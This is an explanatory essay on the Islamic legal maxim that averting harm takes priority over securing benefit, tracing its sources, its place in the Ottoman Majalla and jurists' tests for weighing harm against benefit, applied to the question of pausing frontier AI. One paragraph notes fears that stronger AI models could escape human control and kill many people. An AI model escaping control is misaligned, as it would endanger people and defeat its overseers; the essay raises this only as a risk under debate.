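# The Islamic Maxim That Averting Harm Comes Before Securing Benefit, and Whether It Favors Pausing Frontier AI

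## The maxim and why it is applied to frontier AI

"Averting harm takes priority over securing benefit" (*dar' al-mafasid muqaddam 'ala jalb al-masalih*) is a maxim of Islamic law that jurists use when an act would bring both benefit and harm. Modern jurists have applied it to polygamy, vaccination and seats in parliament. It also bears on whether people, Muslim or not, should stop building frontier AI, which may cure diseases but may also kill very many people. Muslim jurists do not give all their rules the same authority, and many of them apply this one only when neither the harm nor the benefit clearly outweighs the other.

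### What a legal maxim is

A legal maxim (*qa'ida fiqhiyya*, plural *qawa'id fiqhiyya*) is a short general statement that jurists use to group many separate rulings. A common definition goes back to Taj al-Din al-Subki (d. 1370), a jurist of the Shafi'i school, one of the four Sunni schools of law alongside the Hanafi, Maliki and Hanbali. *Legal Maxims (qawāʿid fiqhiyya) in Yūsuf al-Qaraḍāwī’s Jurisprudence and Fatwas* (Shaham 2020) gives it as "a general rule which applies to all or most of its related particulars". The words "or most" are important because they allow for exceptions. *Islamic Legal Maxims*, by Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, quotes the Maliki jurist al-Shatibi (d. 1388) as likewise saying that maxims hold generally and admit exceptions, because the law addresses what generally happens.

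Jurists work out Islamic law from the Qur'an and the hadith (reports of the Prophet's words and deeds). A few maxims repeat a hadith word for word, such as "There shall be no harm nor any reciprocation of harm", but most are jurists' own formulations rather than scripture. *Uncovering the Bedrock* (Yaqeen Institute, 2021) explains that jurists inferred some of these from verses and hadiths, and arrived at others by noticing a pattern in rulings they had already given and putting it into words.

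No Qur'anic verse or hadith contains the wording of the maxim about harm and benefit. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah, in *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims*, find support for it in Qur'an 2:219, according to which drinking and gambling bring people some benefit but a greater sin. They also cite a hadith in which the Prophet tells his followers to do as much as they can of what he commands, but simply to refrain from what he forbids. According to Ali Kamali, Saberi and Abedi Sarasia (2024), in *Tahlil adillat ahl al-sunna*, those who accept the maxim derive it from the hadith against inflicting or reciprocating harm.

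A maxim is more general than a ruling (*hukm*), which settles a single case, such as by requiring a man to take down the wall that shuts the light out of his neighbor's house. That ruling rests on the maxim that harm must be removed, which also covers defective goods, polluted water and incompetent doctors.

### Whether a maxim can ground a ruling by itself

Jurists have long disagreed about whether a ruling may rest on a maxim alone. Muhsin and colleagues list three reasons against it. First, a maxim has exceptions, and the case at hand may be one of them. Second, many maxims come from a survey of particular rulings or from the reasoning of individual scholars, and may not be certain enough to be binding. Third, jurists derived the maxims from rulings, so basing rulings on the maxims may be circular.

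Muhsin and colleagues themselves take the opposite view, and they answer the charge of circularity well. The reasoning is circular only if a jurist uses a maxim to prove the same rulings it was drawn from, and a new case is not among those. On certainty, they point out that scholars have accepted general rules drawn from particular cases as a proper means of expounding the law. They argue less convincingly that an apparent exception really falls under some other maxim. That may be so, but a jurist with a new case still has to work out which maxim governs it, and the wording of the maxim will not settle that.

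They set conditions for applying the maxim. It must rest on the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, or on sound reasoning from particular cases, and it gives way wherever it conflicts with those texts. The case must match the maxim, and the person drawing the inference must be qualified for *ijtihad*, independent legal reasoning.

Some eminent premodern jurists gave maxims considerable authority. According to Shaham, al-Juwayni (d. 1085) held that if jurists capable of independent reasoning died out, people could rely on maxims that were precise, limited in number and easily known from scripture. Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) ranked the universal maxims beside legal theory as sources of the law. Yılmaz (2025), in *Legal Maxims in Ottoman Law (Literature and Functions)*, recounts that the Ottoman jurist Nazirzade (d. 1651) collected maxims that could serve as evidence for his own fatwas (legal opinions)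 and arranged them alphabetically for later use.

The opposite view prevailed, at least officially, in the Majalla, the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code. Its drafting commission reported that the maxims were of great value for connecting legal questions but were not enough for a judge to decide a case "in the absence of any more explicit authority". The report appears in the *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English translation based on the work of C. A. Hooper. According to Shaham, modern jurists also treat maxims as guidance and inspiration, not as a sufficient basis for deciding new cases.

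Yaqeen Institute tries to reconcile the two camps, and its attempt seems right, though incomplete. How far a jurist may rely on a maxim depends on the maxim and the question. A maxim that repeats a hadith is safer than one derived from a handful of rulings, and a maxim that spans more areas of law is likely to have more exceptions. If a school has a settled answer, the jurist should use it. A maxim may carry more weight in a case without precedent, provided that the case is closely analogous to settled ones.

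No classical manual contains a ruling on advanced AI, so it is the sort of subject on which jurists turn to maxims. But whether it resembles the settled cases is open to argument. A dispute over a wall or a faulty purchase affects a few people, and a judge can inspect the harm, whereas the feared harm from AI may reach everyone and has not yet happened. The maxim can support an argument about AI, but whoever makes that argument has to show that AI is similar enough to the settled cases.

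Muhammad 'Abduh (d. 1905), the Egyptian reformer, invoked the maxim against polygamy. He reasoned that if something the law permits comes to cause a harm it did not cause in the past, the law must change to suit the present. An opponent of further AI development could use the same reasoning, since it allows a lawful activity to become unlawful as its effects change. Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian jurist whose fatwas Shaham studies, cited the maxim in favor of using the map of the human genome to prevent hereditary disease, and to support parents' duty to vaccinate their children against polio. Because disease is itself a harm, using a medical technology can count as averting harm, so the maxim has no built-in bias against new inventions.

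### The wording and its path to the Majalla

In the Arabic, *dar'* means warding off, and *jalb* means drawing something toward oneself, hence securing it. *Al-mafasid* are harms, from a root associated with spoiling and corruption, and *al-masalih* are benefits, from a root associated with soundness and good order. *Muqaddam 'ala* means "placed ahead of". Translated very literally, the maxim reads "the warding off of corruptions is ahead of the drawing in of benefits".

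The maxim has other wordings. Muhsin and colleagues quote it with *awla min*, "better than" or "more fitting than", where Shaham has *muqaddam 'ala*. Kamali, in *Qawa‘id al-Fiqh*, gives an early version with *manafi'*, "advantages", in place of *masalih*, and Vaezi (2016), in the Persian study *Ta'ammuli dar qa'ida-ingari*, records one that begins with *daf'*, "pushing away". The difference between "better than", which may sound milder, and "takes priority over" seems to matter little, since Muhsin and colleagues explain the *awla* form by saying that avoiding harm "takes precedence", while Shaham renders *muqaddam 'ala* as "is preferred to". None of these wordings specifies how much more a harm should count, so they cannot resolve the dispute over whether the maxim works as a veto, as extra weight on one side or as a tie-breaker.

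Kamali counts the priority of preventing evil among the early maxims. Hanafi jurists were the first to compile lists of maxims, and Kamali credits the Iraqi jurist al-Dabbas with seventeen and al-Karkhi (d. 952) with thirty-nine. In the thirteenth century, the Shafi'i jurist 'Izz al-Din ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262) wrote a whole book on benefit and harm, *Qawa'id al-ahkam fi masalih al-anam*. Dar al-Ifta sums up its purpose as an instruction to bring together what benefits and avert what corrupts.

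Collections of maxims multiplied over the next hundred years, especially among the Shafi'is. According to Shaham, Shafi'i legal theory had become so entangled with theology and logic that lesser jurists were reluctant to issue fatwas, so the maxims gave them a simpler way to answer new questions. Two later collections, by the Shafi'i al-Suyuti (d. 1505) and the Hanafi Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563), became standard works. Both place the maxim about averting harm under the broader rule that harm must be removed.

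Ibn Nujaym's book soon reached the Ottoman capital, and Yılmaz counts nearly two hundred manuscript copies in Anatolian libraries. Al-Khadimi (d. 1762), a scholar from the region of Konya, later added a list of 153 maxims to a textbook of legal theory. When the Ottoman state wrote its civil code, the drafters drew on both men's work, and 65 of al-Khadimi's maxims match maxims in the code.

The Majalla served judges in the new state courts, who had little training in Islamic jurisprudence, and religious judges, who had trouble telling which of many conflicting Hanafi opinions to apply. Its first part, which includes the maxims, took effect on 20 April 1869. Articles 2 to 100 are the maxims, and article 30 reads, in the English translation, "Repelling an evil is preferable to securing a benefit." It gives no example or condition, although article 1 warns that a few of the maxims, taken alone,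 have exceptions.

Article 30 is one of a group of rules about harm. Article 26 permits a private injury to prevent a public one, as in the ban on incompetent physicians. Articles 28 and 29 require choosing the lesser of two evils, and article 31 requires removing injury as far as possible. Quoting article 30 alone leaves out rules that may support a different conclusion, for instance where refraining from an act also does harm. The code also deals with matters such as sales, leases and debts. Applying article 30 to a technology that affects whole societies therefore takes it well beyond the purpose for which the drafters wrote it down, though the maxim itself was never confined to commerce.

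### Harms, benefits and their ranks

A *mafsada* (plural *mafasid*) is a harm or corruption, in this life or the next, that the law seeks to prevent. A *maslaha* (plural *masalih*) is a benefit or interest that the law seeks to secure. If a man builds a high wall on his own land, the privacy he gains is a *maslaha*. If the wall darkens his neighbor's rooms, that is a *mafsada*, and Yaqeen Institute lists the removal of such structures among the standard applications of the law against harm. Most cases mix benefit and harm in this way. IslamOnline's *Qa'idat dar' al-mafsada muqaddam 'ala jalb al-maslaha* quotes Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's observation that pure benefits are rare to explain why jurists need a rule for conflicts between the two.

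Jurists rank interests in three levels. The highest level is the five necessities (*daruriyyat*), which are religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Bread for a starving person, for example, protects life. The second level is needs (*hajiyyat*), such as being able to rent a home when one cannot afford to buy. People could survive without these, but only with hardship. The lowest level is improvements (*tahsiniyyat*), such as clean clothes, which make life more decent or pleasant. The ranking matters when comparing harms. Shaham reports that al-Qaradawi considers damage to a necessity graver than damage to a need or an improvement.

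An argument about a new technology also starts from default permissibility (*ibaha*), the presumption that a thing is lawful until there is evidence against it. Kamali traces this presumption to Qur'an 2:29, which says that God created everything on earth for people's benefit, and to a hadith that whatever God has passed over in silence is forgiven. A Muslim who buys a new kind of kitchen appliance, for example, does not have to find a text that allows it. Building AI is likewise presumed lawful, and anyone who would forbid it has to produce the evidence.

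### Frontier AI and the meaning of a pause

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. In late 2026 the leading models, from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, write software, solve research problems in mathematics and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. People who want this work to continue expect it to yield new medicines, faster science and greater wealth. Others fear that stronger models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack the systems cities depend on, or could escape human control and kill many people, possibly everyone. A pause here means a halt to building AI more capable than today's, either for a set time or until developers meet stated conditions. Existing systems may stay in use, so a hospital that already reads scans with AI could keep doing so.

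The maxim is relevant to frontier AI because making models more capable may lead to both the cures people hope for and the catastrophe they fear. However, Muslim writers on AI have mostly discussed particular uses of it, not a halt to its development. Anyone who uses the maxim to argue for or against a pause is extending premises that jurists framed for other cases, and a jurist may accept those premises but reject the extension.

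## When the priority applies: the jurists' three cases

Few jurists use the maxim to rule out every act that does both good and harm, though taken by itself it seems to do so. Most ask whether someone could avoid the harm and still keep the benefit, and if not, which of the two is greater. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's *Qawa'id al-ahkam* contains a classic statement of this procedure.

### Why mixed acts need a comparison

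Al-Shatibi observed that food, clothing, housing and marriage all take toil to obtain, and that acts everyone recognizes as harmful still bring somebody pleasure or profit. A little harm cannot be enough to make an act unlawful, or farming would be forbidden because it wears out the farmer. Nor can a little benefit be enough to make an act lawful, since theft enriches the thief. Al-Shatibi therefore classed each act by whether benefit or harm predominates, and in IslamOnline's summary of his view, the weaker side does not count in law.

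Ibn 'Abd al-Salam agreed about the comparison but described the weaker side differently. In his shorter book, *al-Fawa'id fi ikhtisar al-maqasid*, he wrote that an accompanying benefit can make a forbidden harm permissible, recommended or even obligatory, but it is still a harm. His examples include cutting off a rotting hand and pulling an aching tooth. A dentist who pulls the tooth acts rightly but still hurts the patient, and so has a reason to cause as little pain as possible. Al-Shatibi's formula, taken literally, leaves the dentist with less reason to limit the pain.

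### Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's procedure

The first step is to check whether people can avert the harm and secure the benefit together. If they can, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam tells them to do both. Jabir and 'Aql (2005), in *al-Ta'arud wa-l-tarjih bayna al-masalih wa-l-mafasid*, give an example in which two duties collide. A pilgrim must reach the plain of 'Arafa, near Mecca, before the night ends or lose his pilgrimage, and he has not yet performed the night prayer. He has time for the journey or a normal prayer, but not both. Some jurists told him to skip the prayer, and others told him to stay and pray. Jabir and 'Aql endorse a third answer, that he pray on the way, using the form of prayer the law allows people in danger.

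Jabir and 'Aql add that Hanafi jurists reverse the order, looking for the weightier side before they try to combine the two. A Hanafi could therefore give up a benefit that another jurist would have tried to save.

When it is impossible both to avert the harm and to secure the benefit, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam weighs one against the other without giving harm extra weight. If the harm is greater, he averts it and accepts the loss of the benefit. If the benefit is greater, he takes it and accepts the harm. In *al-Fawa'id* he uses the same phrase, "we do not mind", for the benefit lost in the first case and the harm done in the second.

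#### When the harm is greater: wine and gambling

For cases where the harm is greater, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam uses Qur'an 2:219, the verse on wine and gambling, as his model. In the passage IslamOnline quotes, he comments that God forbade them because their harm is greater than their benefit. The verse compares their real benefits with their harms and states which is greater.

Jabir and 'Aql identify the benefits of wine and gambling as merchants' profits from selling wine and gamblers' winnings. The harms they list are that drink takes away people's reason, and that both habits cause quarrels and hatred and keep people from worship and their other duties. Of the five necessities, these harms damage intellect and religion, while the benefit is money that people could earn in other ways.

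The verse is weaker evidence for the maxim than its frequent citation suggests. Many commentators hold that the outright ban came with a later verse, Qur'an 5:90. If so, 2:219 explains the ban but does not impose it. More importantly, the harm in 2:219 is greater than the benefit, so the verse cannot show what to do when the two are equal. Muhsin and colleagues cite it in support of the maxim, but someone who gave harm no special priority would reach the same verdict on wine.

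#### When the benefit is greater

Ransoming prisoners is an example of the opposite case. Ahmad (2008), in *Metode Pentarjihan Maslahah Dan Mafsadah Dalam Hukum Islam Semasa*, explains that the payment costs the Muslims money and may strengthen their enemy, but it saves the captives, so the Muslims may pay if nothing else will free them. Farmers may likewise grow grapes even though a winery may buy some of the crop, because grapes are mainly food and are comparatively rarely used for wine.

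A benefit can also override a precautionary ban. Al-Burnu records in *Al-Wajeez fi Iydah Qawaid al-Fiqh al-Kulliyah* the rule that an act forbidden only because it may lead to something worse becomes lawful when it brings an outweighing benefit. This is why a doctor may look at parts of a patient's body that others may not see.

Some jurists accepted far graver harms on the same reasoning. Jabir and 'Aql quote the Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), who held that an army in an obligatory war may use catapults even if the stones kill women and children, though it may not kill them deliberately. One may well reject that judgment, but it shows that a jurist could admit a harm to life, one of the five necessities, and still not treat it as decisive.

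Ahmad therefore warns against using the maxim freely when the two sides are unequal. He complains that many people now forbid what God has made lawful simply by citing it, without examining how it properly applies.

#### When the two are equal

Ibn 'Abd al-Salam writes in *Qawa'id al-ahkam* that if benefits and harms are equal, one may choose between them or suspend judgment. He does not explain when to do which, and he adds that people may disagree about how harms compare. *Al-Fawa'id* has no rule for a tie between a benefit and a harm, but it allows a person to choose between two equal benefits or two equal harms, and sometimes to draw lots.

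This answer is surprising because it leaves the maxim with no effect. If averting harm took priority over an equal benefit, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam could not offer a free choice between them. His words fit IslamOnline's conclusions that scholars have long disagreed about the maxim, and that when he puts a harm first, he does so because it is greater, not because it is a harm.

The free choice does not extend to someone who does not know which side is greater. Jabir and 'Aql quote Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's advice that when an act's benefits and harms are hidden from us, we should hold back until we can see a benefit that is free of harm or outweighs it. In *al-Fawa'id* he makes it a duty to investigate when the difference between a harm and a benefit is unclear, and he says that God rewards the intention of a person who investigates and gets it wrong. On his account, then, a jurist has to establish that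 the two sides are equal before choosing freely, and two people who call a matter evenly balanced without having looked into it still have to investigate.

### Al-Subki's qualification

According to later writers, Taj al-Din al-Subki, who died about a century after Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, said that averting harm takes priority over securing benefit only when the two are equal. He is said to have reached this view from the maxim's exceptions, which all involved a large benefit and a lighter harm. If securing a clearly larger benefit takes priority, and averting a clearly larger harm would take priority even without the maxim, then the maxim can change the outcome only when the two are equal.

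His contemporary al-Zarkashi (d. 1392) recorded a related dispute among legal theorists, which IslamOnline reproduces. Suppose a jurist bases a ruling on some benefit, and a critic points to a harm at least as great. The theorists disagreed about whether the benefit is still a reason for the ruling. Most, including Ibn al-Hajib (d. 1249), thought it was not. They appealed to the priority of averting harm and to ordinary usage, since people do not call something a benefit when it comes with an equal drawback. For example, nobody would call a sale profitable if it brought in ten coins and cost the seller ten.

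Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) and al-Baydawi, another Shafi'i theorist, replied that the benefit remains a reason even though something opposes it. Yet neither camp would act on it. Al-Zarkashi explains that acting on the benefit when it only equals the harm would mean preferring one side without any ground. In practice, both camps are close to al-Subki and stricter than Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, who leaves a person free to choose and therefore to go ahead.

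Jabir and 'Aql also favor averting harm when harm and benefit are equal, but they doubt that real ties are common. They think an apparent tie usually reflects the limits of what a jurist has found out, so the jurist should keep looking for something that tips the balance. They imagine a ship on fire far from shore. Passengers who stay aboard will burn, and those who jump expect to drown. The options look equal, and the passengers might choose either. But a swimmer has some hope of rescue, and Jabir and 'Aql think drowning is less painful than burning, so they lean toward jumping.

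Their advice to look hard for small differences is sensible, but it leaves fewer ties for the maxim to decide.

### The exceptions in al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym

Al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym, who wrote the two standard collections of maxims, word this one to allow exceptions. *Qa'idat dar' al-mafsada muqaddam 'ala jalb al-maslaha ma'a namadhij tatbiqiyya* (Al-'Aydudi, 2021) cites Ibn Nujaym's explanation that averting harm *usually* comes first because the law places more emphasis on what it forbids than on what it commands.

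The examples that al-'Aydudi takes from Ibn Nujaym mostly concern small matters. Muslims who wash before prayer should rinse the mouth and nose thoroughly, but not while fasting, when they might swallow water. They should run wet fingers through their hair, but not during the pilgrimage, when they must avoid pulling any out. A woman who needs to bathe before prayer, and has nothing to screen her from men, should delay the bath. In each case the person gives up rather little and can still get most of the benefit in a milder form or at a later time. These examples are poor evidence for what the maxim requires when the benefit is large and there is no other way to get it.

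Both authors then list cases in which the benefit outweighs the harm. One is prayer when a worshipper cannot meet all its conditions, such as being ritually clean, covering the body and facing Mecca. Praying without meeting them all is irreverent, and so a harm. But a man who has lost his clothes in a shipwreck should pray anyway, because the prayer is worth more than the missing condition. Ahmad, citing Ibn Taymiyya, adds that someone who could wash off an impurity only by letting the time for prayer run out should pray with the impurity. If the maxim had no exceptions, these people would have to miss the prayer to avoid praying irreverently.

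Lying to reconcile people is another of the listed exceptions. The law forbids lying, but if two brothers have stopped speaking, a friend may tell each that the other still speaks of him with affection, because the benefit of ending the quarrel is greater than the harm of the lie. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet says that a person who makes peace between people in this way is not a liar. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam goes further in *al-Fawa'id*, writing that a useful lie is sometimes obligatory and a harmful truth forbidden.

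Al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym remark that such exceptions amount to choosing the lesser of two harms. The brothers' quarrel is itself a harm, so the friend who lies is averting one. But most large benefits can also be described as averting a harm, as a good harvest averts hunger. If a jurist may always describe a benefit this way, the maxim will seldom count against it, which is one reason jurists dispute how much the maxim adds to ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

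### How jurists decide whether a harm and a benefit are comparable

Exact equality between a harm and a benefit is rare and nobody could measure it, so the practical question is whether they are comparable, meaning that neither clearly outweighs the other. Modern writers have collected the tests that earlier jurists used to judge this. Al-Fawwaz and Sama'i (2007), in *Kulliyyat al-tarjih bayna al-masalih al-mutazahima*, group the rules for choosing between benefits under strength of effect, breadth of benefit and likelihood. Jabir and 'Aql use rank, reach and likelihood, and Ahmad also considers size and permanence.

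#### Rank

The most familiar test is the order of necessities, needs and improvements. Jabir and 'Aql apply it to factories whose waste damages nearby farms. Both industries serve the public, so the number of people who benefit may not decide which takes priority. But farms produce food, a necessity, while most factories make things people could do without, so the farms should come first.

Ahmad ranks necessities above needs and improvements, so securing a benefit to a necessity comes before averting a harm to a need or an improvement, and averting a harm to a necessity comes before securing a need or an improvement. Among the necessities, he ranks religion and life above property, which is why the captives' freedom is worth the ransom.

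A jurist has to consider the size and likelihood of the harm and the benefit, as well as the rank of the interests they affect, because a small risk to a higher-ranking interest can be worth taking for a large gain to a lower one. Merchants who traveled by sea, for example, risked their lives for property, and jurists did not forbid trade on those grounds.

#### Size

Ibn 'Abd al-Salam gives benefit and harm a rough common measure. In *al-Fawa'id* he defines a benefit as a pleasure or joy, or the cause of one, and a harm as a pain or grief, or the cause of one. Even the smallest counts, such as half a date given to someone hungry. But he holds that nothing in this world compares with the rewards and punishments of the next, which are greater and last longer.

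Ahmad proposes a practical way to judge the size of an interest, by asking how bad things would be if it were neglected. He gives the example of a government that cannot afford both luxury building projects and help for the poor. Wealthy people would lose a chance to become wealthier if the projects were dropped, while neglecting the poor would cause suffering and may in time make the country weak and disorderly. The government should therefore help the poor. This example compares two benefits, but the same test can compare a benefit with a harm.

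#### Reach

A harm or benefit that affects many people counts for more than one of the same kind that affects a few. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam writes that rescuing a group from death is not like rescuing one or two people. Jabir and 'Aql find the same principle in the Prophet's ban on townspeople acting as brokers for traders from the desert. Brokerage is normally a lawful way to earn a living, but here it would raise prices for the whole town.

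The option that saves more lives is not always permitted, though. Jabir and 'Aql report from Ibn 'Abd al-Salam and the Hanbali jurist Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya (d. 1350) the case of a ship about to sink in a storm. The passengers know that all of them will drown unless they lighten the ship by throwing some people overboard. They may not do it, even by drawing lots, because every passenger has an equal right to life.

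Yet Jabir and 'Aql also report that an army may shoot at an enemy sheltering behind captives if there is no other way to stop him and holding back would certainly destroy the community. The two rulings are hard to reconcile if reach is only a matter of numbers. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111), the Shafi'i theologian and jurist, distinguished them by the kind of group at stake. The passengers are a limited number of people, whereas the army is protecting the Muslim community as a whole. On his account, the survival of a whole community is a different sort of interest from the survival of any number of its members.

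#### Duration

Lasting effects outweigh passing ones. Ahmad would rather see a rich man endow a school or support poor students than repeat the pilgrimage every year, because an endowment keeps doing good. Jabir and 'Aql add a related test, whether a person can replace what is lost. A man at prayer who sees a blind man or a child in mortal danger must break off and help, because he can pray later but can't restore a lost life.

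In Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's rules on truces, the length of a truce can change whether it is lawful. He says in *al-Fawa'id* that a truce with non-Muslims protects Muslims' rights and prevents bloodshed, but leaves unbelief in place, which he counts as a harm. A truce of four months is lawful, but one of more than a year normally is not, because the harm has become too great. He says jurists disagree about the lengths in between because these could be grouped with either the lawful or the unlawful ones. If the Muslims are in desperate need and afraid, they may agree to ten years, since the truce then brings a very large benefit and refusing it would do great harm.

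The example rests on premises from medieval warfare, but its structure is still instructive. Harm and benefit are comparable only for truces of intermediate length, and those are the ones jurists disagree about. For shorter or longer truces, the answer is clear. When the Muslims' situation changes, a length of truce that was plainly unlawful becomes lawful, even though the harm that made it unlawful remains.

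#### Likelihood

Ibn 'Abd al-Salam divides worldly benefits and harms into certain, probable and imagined. He admits that most decisions have to rest on probability because certainty is seldom available. People may rely on probability because well-founded expectations usually prove true. He adds in *al-Fawa'id* that the strength of the expectation varies with the gravity of the benefit or harm and the urgency of the need. He does not turn this into a scale, and jurists argue about how much evidence a feared harm needs before it counts.

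Jabir and 'Aql hold that a certain benefit comes before a probable one, and a probable one before one that is merely imagined. In their example, a guardian investing an orphan's money has to choose between a deal that is sure to make a profit and one that might make a larger profit. The guardian must take the sure profit.

Someone who multiplied each profit by its probability might choose differently. If the sure deal earned 100 coins and the other had an even chance of earning 300 or nothing, the riskier deal would earn 150 on average, but the guardian must still refuse it. A guardian has a special duty to be careful with an orphan's property, so the example does not prove that jurists would reject such arithmetic everywhere. It does suggest that they treat likelihood as a separate test, not just as a way to discount a benefit.

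#### When the tests disagree

The tests often agree, as they do for wine, but they sometimes conflict, as when a harm is grave but unlikely and the benefit is modest but certain. Jabir and 'Aql and Ahmad do not explain how to weigh one test against another. Most of their examples vary one factor and keep the others roughly level, which makes the examples clear but leaves mixed cases to the jurist's judgment. Careful people are most likely to disagree in mixed cases about whether a harm and a benefit are comparable at all, and so about whether the maxim applies.

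### A worked case: the diseased hand

Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's example of the rotting hand illustrates the whole procedure. Suppose a man has gangrene in one hand and his surgeon is considering amputation. The benefit is that he may live, while the harm is that he will lose the hand and face some risk from the operation.

The surgeon first has to ask whether she can save both the man and his hand. If antibiotics and the removal of dead tissue would cure him, she should not amputate, even if amputation would also work. Amputation would cause him a harm that the cure did not require.

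If nothing else will work, she compares the two sides. They are equal in rank, because protecting life includes protecting the body, and in reach, because the same man bears the harm and receives the benefit. Both losses would be permanent, though a man can learn to live with one hand. The losses differ greatly in size, because death would take the hand along with everything else. Likelihood also makes a large difference. Suppose that eight in ten such patients die without the operation, and one in twenty dies because of it. The benefit is then clearly greater, and she should operate. The maxim plays no part in that decision. The lost hand is still a harm, so she should remove no more of the arm than she must.

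By the same comparison, the surgeon should not amputate the hand if the infection is confined to a fingertip and is not spreading. Amputation would spare the man some pain, but the harm of losing the hand outweighs that benefit. Again she does not need the maxim, since the comparison already gives the answer.

Suppose the patient is so weak that the operation is as dangerous as the disease. Jabir and 'Aql report that when a person fears amputating a hand as much as keeping it, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam lets him do either. Jabir and 'Aql would rather keep looking for a reason to favor one side, such as a fact about this particular patient.

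Al-Subki's qualification does not clearly settle the matter if they find none. It gives priority to averting harm in a tie, but it is not obvious which harm he would have the surgeon avert. If the operation is the harm and survival the benefit, she should not operate. If the disease is also a harm, she faces two equal harms, and the maxim does not determine which to avert. Jabir and 'Aql discuss the hand twice, once as a conflict between two equal harms and once as one between a harm and an equal benefit. The patient's condition is the same both times, but the maxim favors leaving the hand alone only under the second description.

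## How strong the priority is: veto, extra weight or tie-breaker

Jurists who accept the maxim can mean different things by "priority". One may hold that a serious harm rules out an act whatever its benefits, another that harm counts for more than an equal benefit, and another that harm decides only close cases. Letters and numbers make these differences easier to see, although jurists do not use them. Zeghli, in *Deduction of Jurisprudence Principles from the Noble Hadiths of the Prophet*, quotes Ibn 'Abd al-Salam's warning that people can determine benefits and harms only approximately.

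### Three decision rules

Let B be an act's benefit and H its harm, measured on the same scale, and suppose nobody can get the benefit without the harm.

On the veto reading, a jurist refuses the act whenever the harm H is significant, however large the benefit B is. On the extra-weight reading, the jurist multiplies H by some number k greater than 1 and refuses when kH exceeds B. If k is 2, a harm counts twice as much as a benefit of the same size. On the tie-breaker reading, the jurist refuses when H is at least roughly equal to B. This is al-Subki's rule with "equal" loosened to "comparable".

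Suppose that B is 100, k is 2, and even a harm of 40 is significant.

| Harm (H) | Veto reading | Extra-weight reading | Tie-breaker reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Refuse | Allow (2 × 40 = 80) | Allow |
| 60 | Refuse | Refuse (2 × 60 = 120) | Allow |
| 100 | Refuse | Refuse (2 × 100 = 200) | Refuse |

If the benefit rises to 1,000 and the harm stays at 100, the act is still forbidden only under the veto reading. A larger k makes the extra-weight reading stricter but never turns it into a veto, because a large enough benefit always outweighs the harm. Ibn 'Abd al-Salam lets people choose freely in a tie, so his view fits none of the three readings.

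The veto reading is close to how many Muslims use the maxim in everyday speech. The Moroccan jurist Ahmad al-Raysuni, in *Jalb al-masalih wa-dar' al-mafasid*, says that preachers and many ordinary people repeat it and take it to mean that someone who finds a harm attached to a benefit should give up the benefit.

Jurists tend to word the rule more narrowly. Zeghli quotes the fourteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Maqqari, who puts averting harm first if it is not apparent that the benefit is weightier. Another of al-Maqqari's rules puts a predominant benefit ahead of a rare harm. Both are tie-breaker rules. The extra-weight reading is harder to find stated explicitly, and neither al-Maqqari nor al-Subki gives anything like a value for k.

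### The hadith on commands and prohibitions

The best-known argument for treating harm and benefit differently comes from a hadith in which the Prophet tells people to avoid what he forbids and to do as much as they can of what he commands. It appears in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, which Sunnis regard as the most reliable. Zeghli cites Ibn Hajar (d. 1449), who wrote a famous commentary on al-Bukhari and who explains that people must avoid what is forbidden even when that is hard, but must carry out commands only as far as they are able. Some scholars inferred that prohibitions carry more weight than commands in Islamic law, a view that Ibn Hajar traces to Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founder of the Hanbali school.

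Al-Raysuni has a simpler explanation. Acting may take strength, money or equipment, but refraining takes none of these, so everyone can always do it. A poor man can refrain from theft as easily as a rich one, but he may not be able to afford the pilgrimage. On this reading, the words "as much as you can" allow for people's limited means without ranking prohibitions above commands.

Al-Raysuni overstates how easy it is to refrain, since a starving man with nothing to eat but pork would die if he refrained. Islamic law lets him eat the pork, so prohibitions also depend on circumstances, which makes the hadith a poor basis for a veto. It is also a poor basis because it concerns things the Prophet has already forbidden, and jurists weighing a new act don't yet know whether it is forbidden.

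The hadith does not support the extra-weight reading either, since it doesn't indicate how much more a harm should count. At most, it supports a tie-breaker when a command and a prohibition both apply to an act and nothing else decides between them. It supports even this only if one rejects al-Raysuni's explanation.

Other hadiths recommend caution, including one in which the Prophet says to leave what causes doubt for what does not. Zeghli quotes the view that a benefit with an equal or nearly equal harm is doubtful in this sense, so people should leave it alone. This view fits the tie-breaker reading well, but it may amount only to advice. Abu al-'Abbas al-Qurtubi, a medieval commentator on Muslim's hadith collection, held that doubtful acts are disliked but not unlawful, because the law has removed them from the class of unlawful things.

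Shi'i jurists cite a similar report, that halting at a doubtful matter is better than plunging into ruin. According to Vaezi, Murtada al-Ansari (d. 1864), a leading Shi'i legal theorist, limited its use to cases where acting might be ruinous and refraining would be safe. When either course might be ruinous, the report gives no reason to prefer refraining. His point also applies to the Sunni hadiths on doubt, and to any decision in which inaction may lead to deaths.

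### Whether the law cares more about prohibitions

Some jurists, including Ibn Nujaym, state as a general principle that the law is more concerned with prohibitions than with commands. In the passage IslamOnline quotes, al-Burnu explains that doing what is forbidden leads to harm, which defeats the lawgiver's wisdom in forbidding it. That alone does not establish that prohibitions carry more weight, since neglecting a command also defeats its purpose.

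The jurists who state the principle draw a weaker conclusion from it than extra weight, which it might seem to favor because greater concern is a matter of degree. Al-Maqqari's rule begins with the law's greater concern for averting harm and ends as a tie-breaker. Al-Burnu says that averting harm usually comes first unless the benefit outweighs the harm. His wording could mean extra weight, if he counts harm double before comparing the two, or a tie-breaker, if he compares them as they stand.

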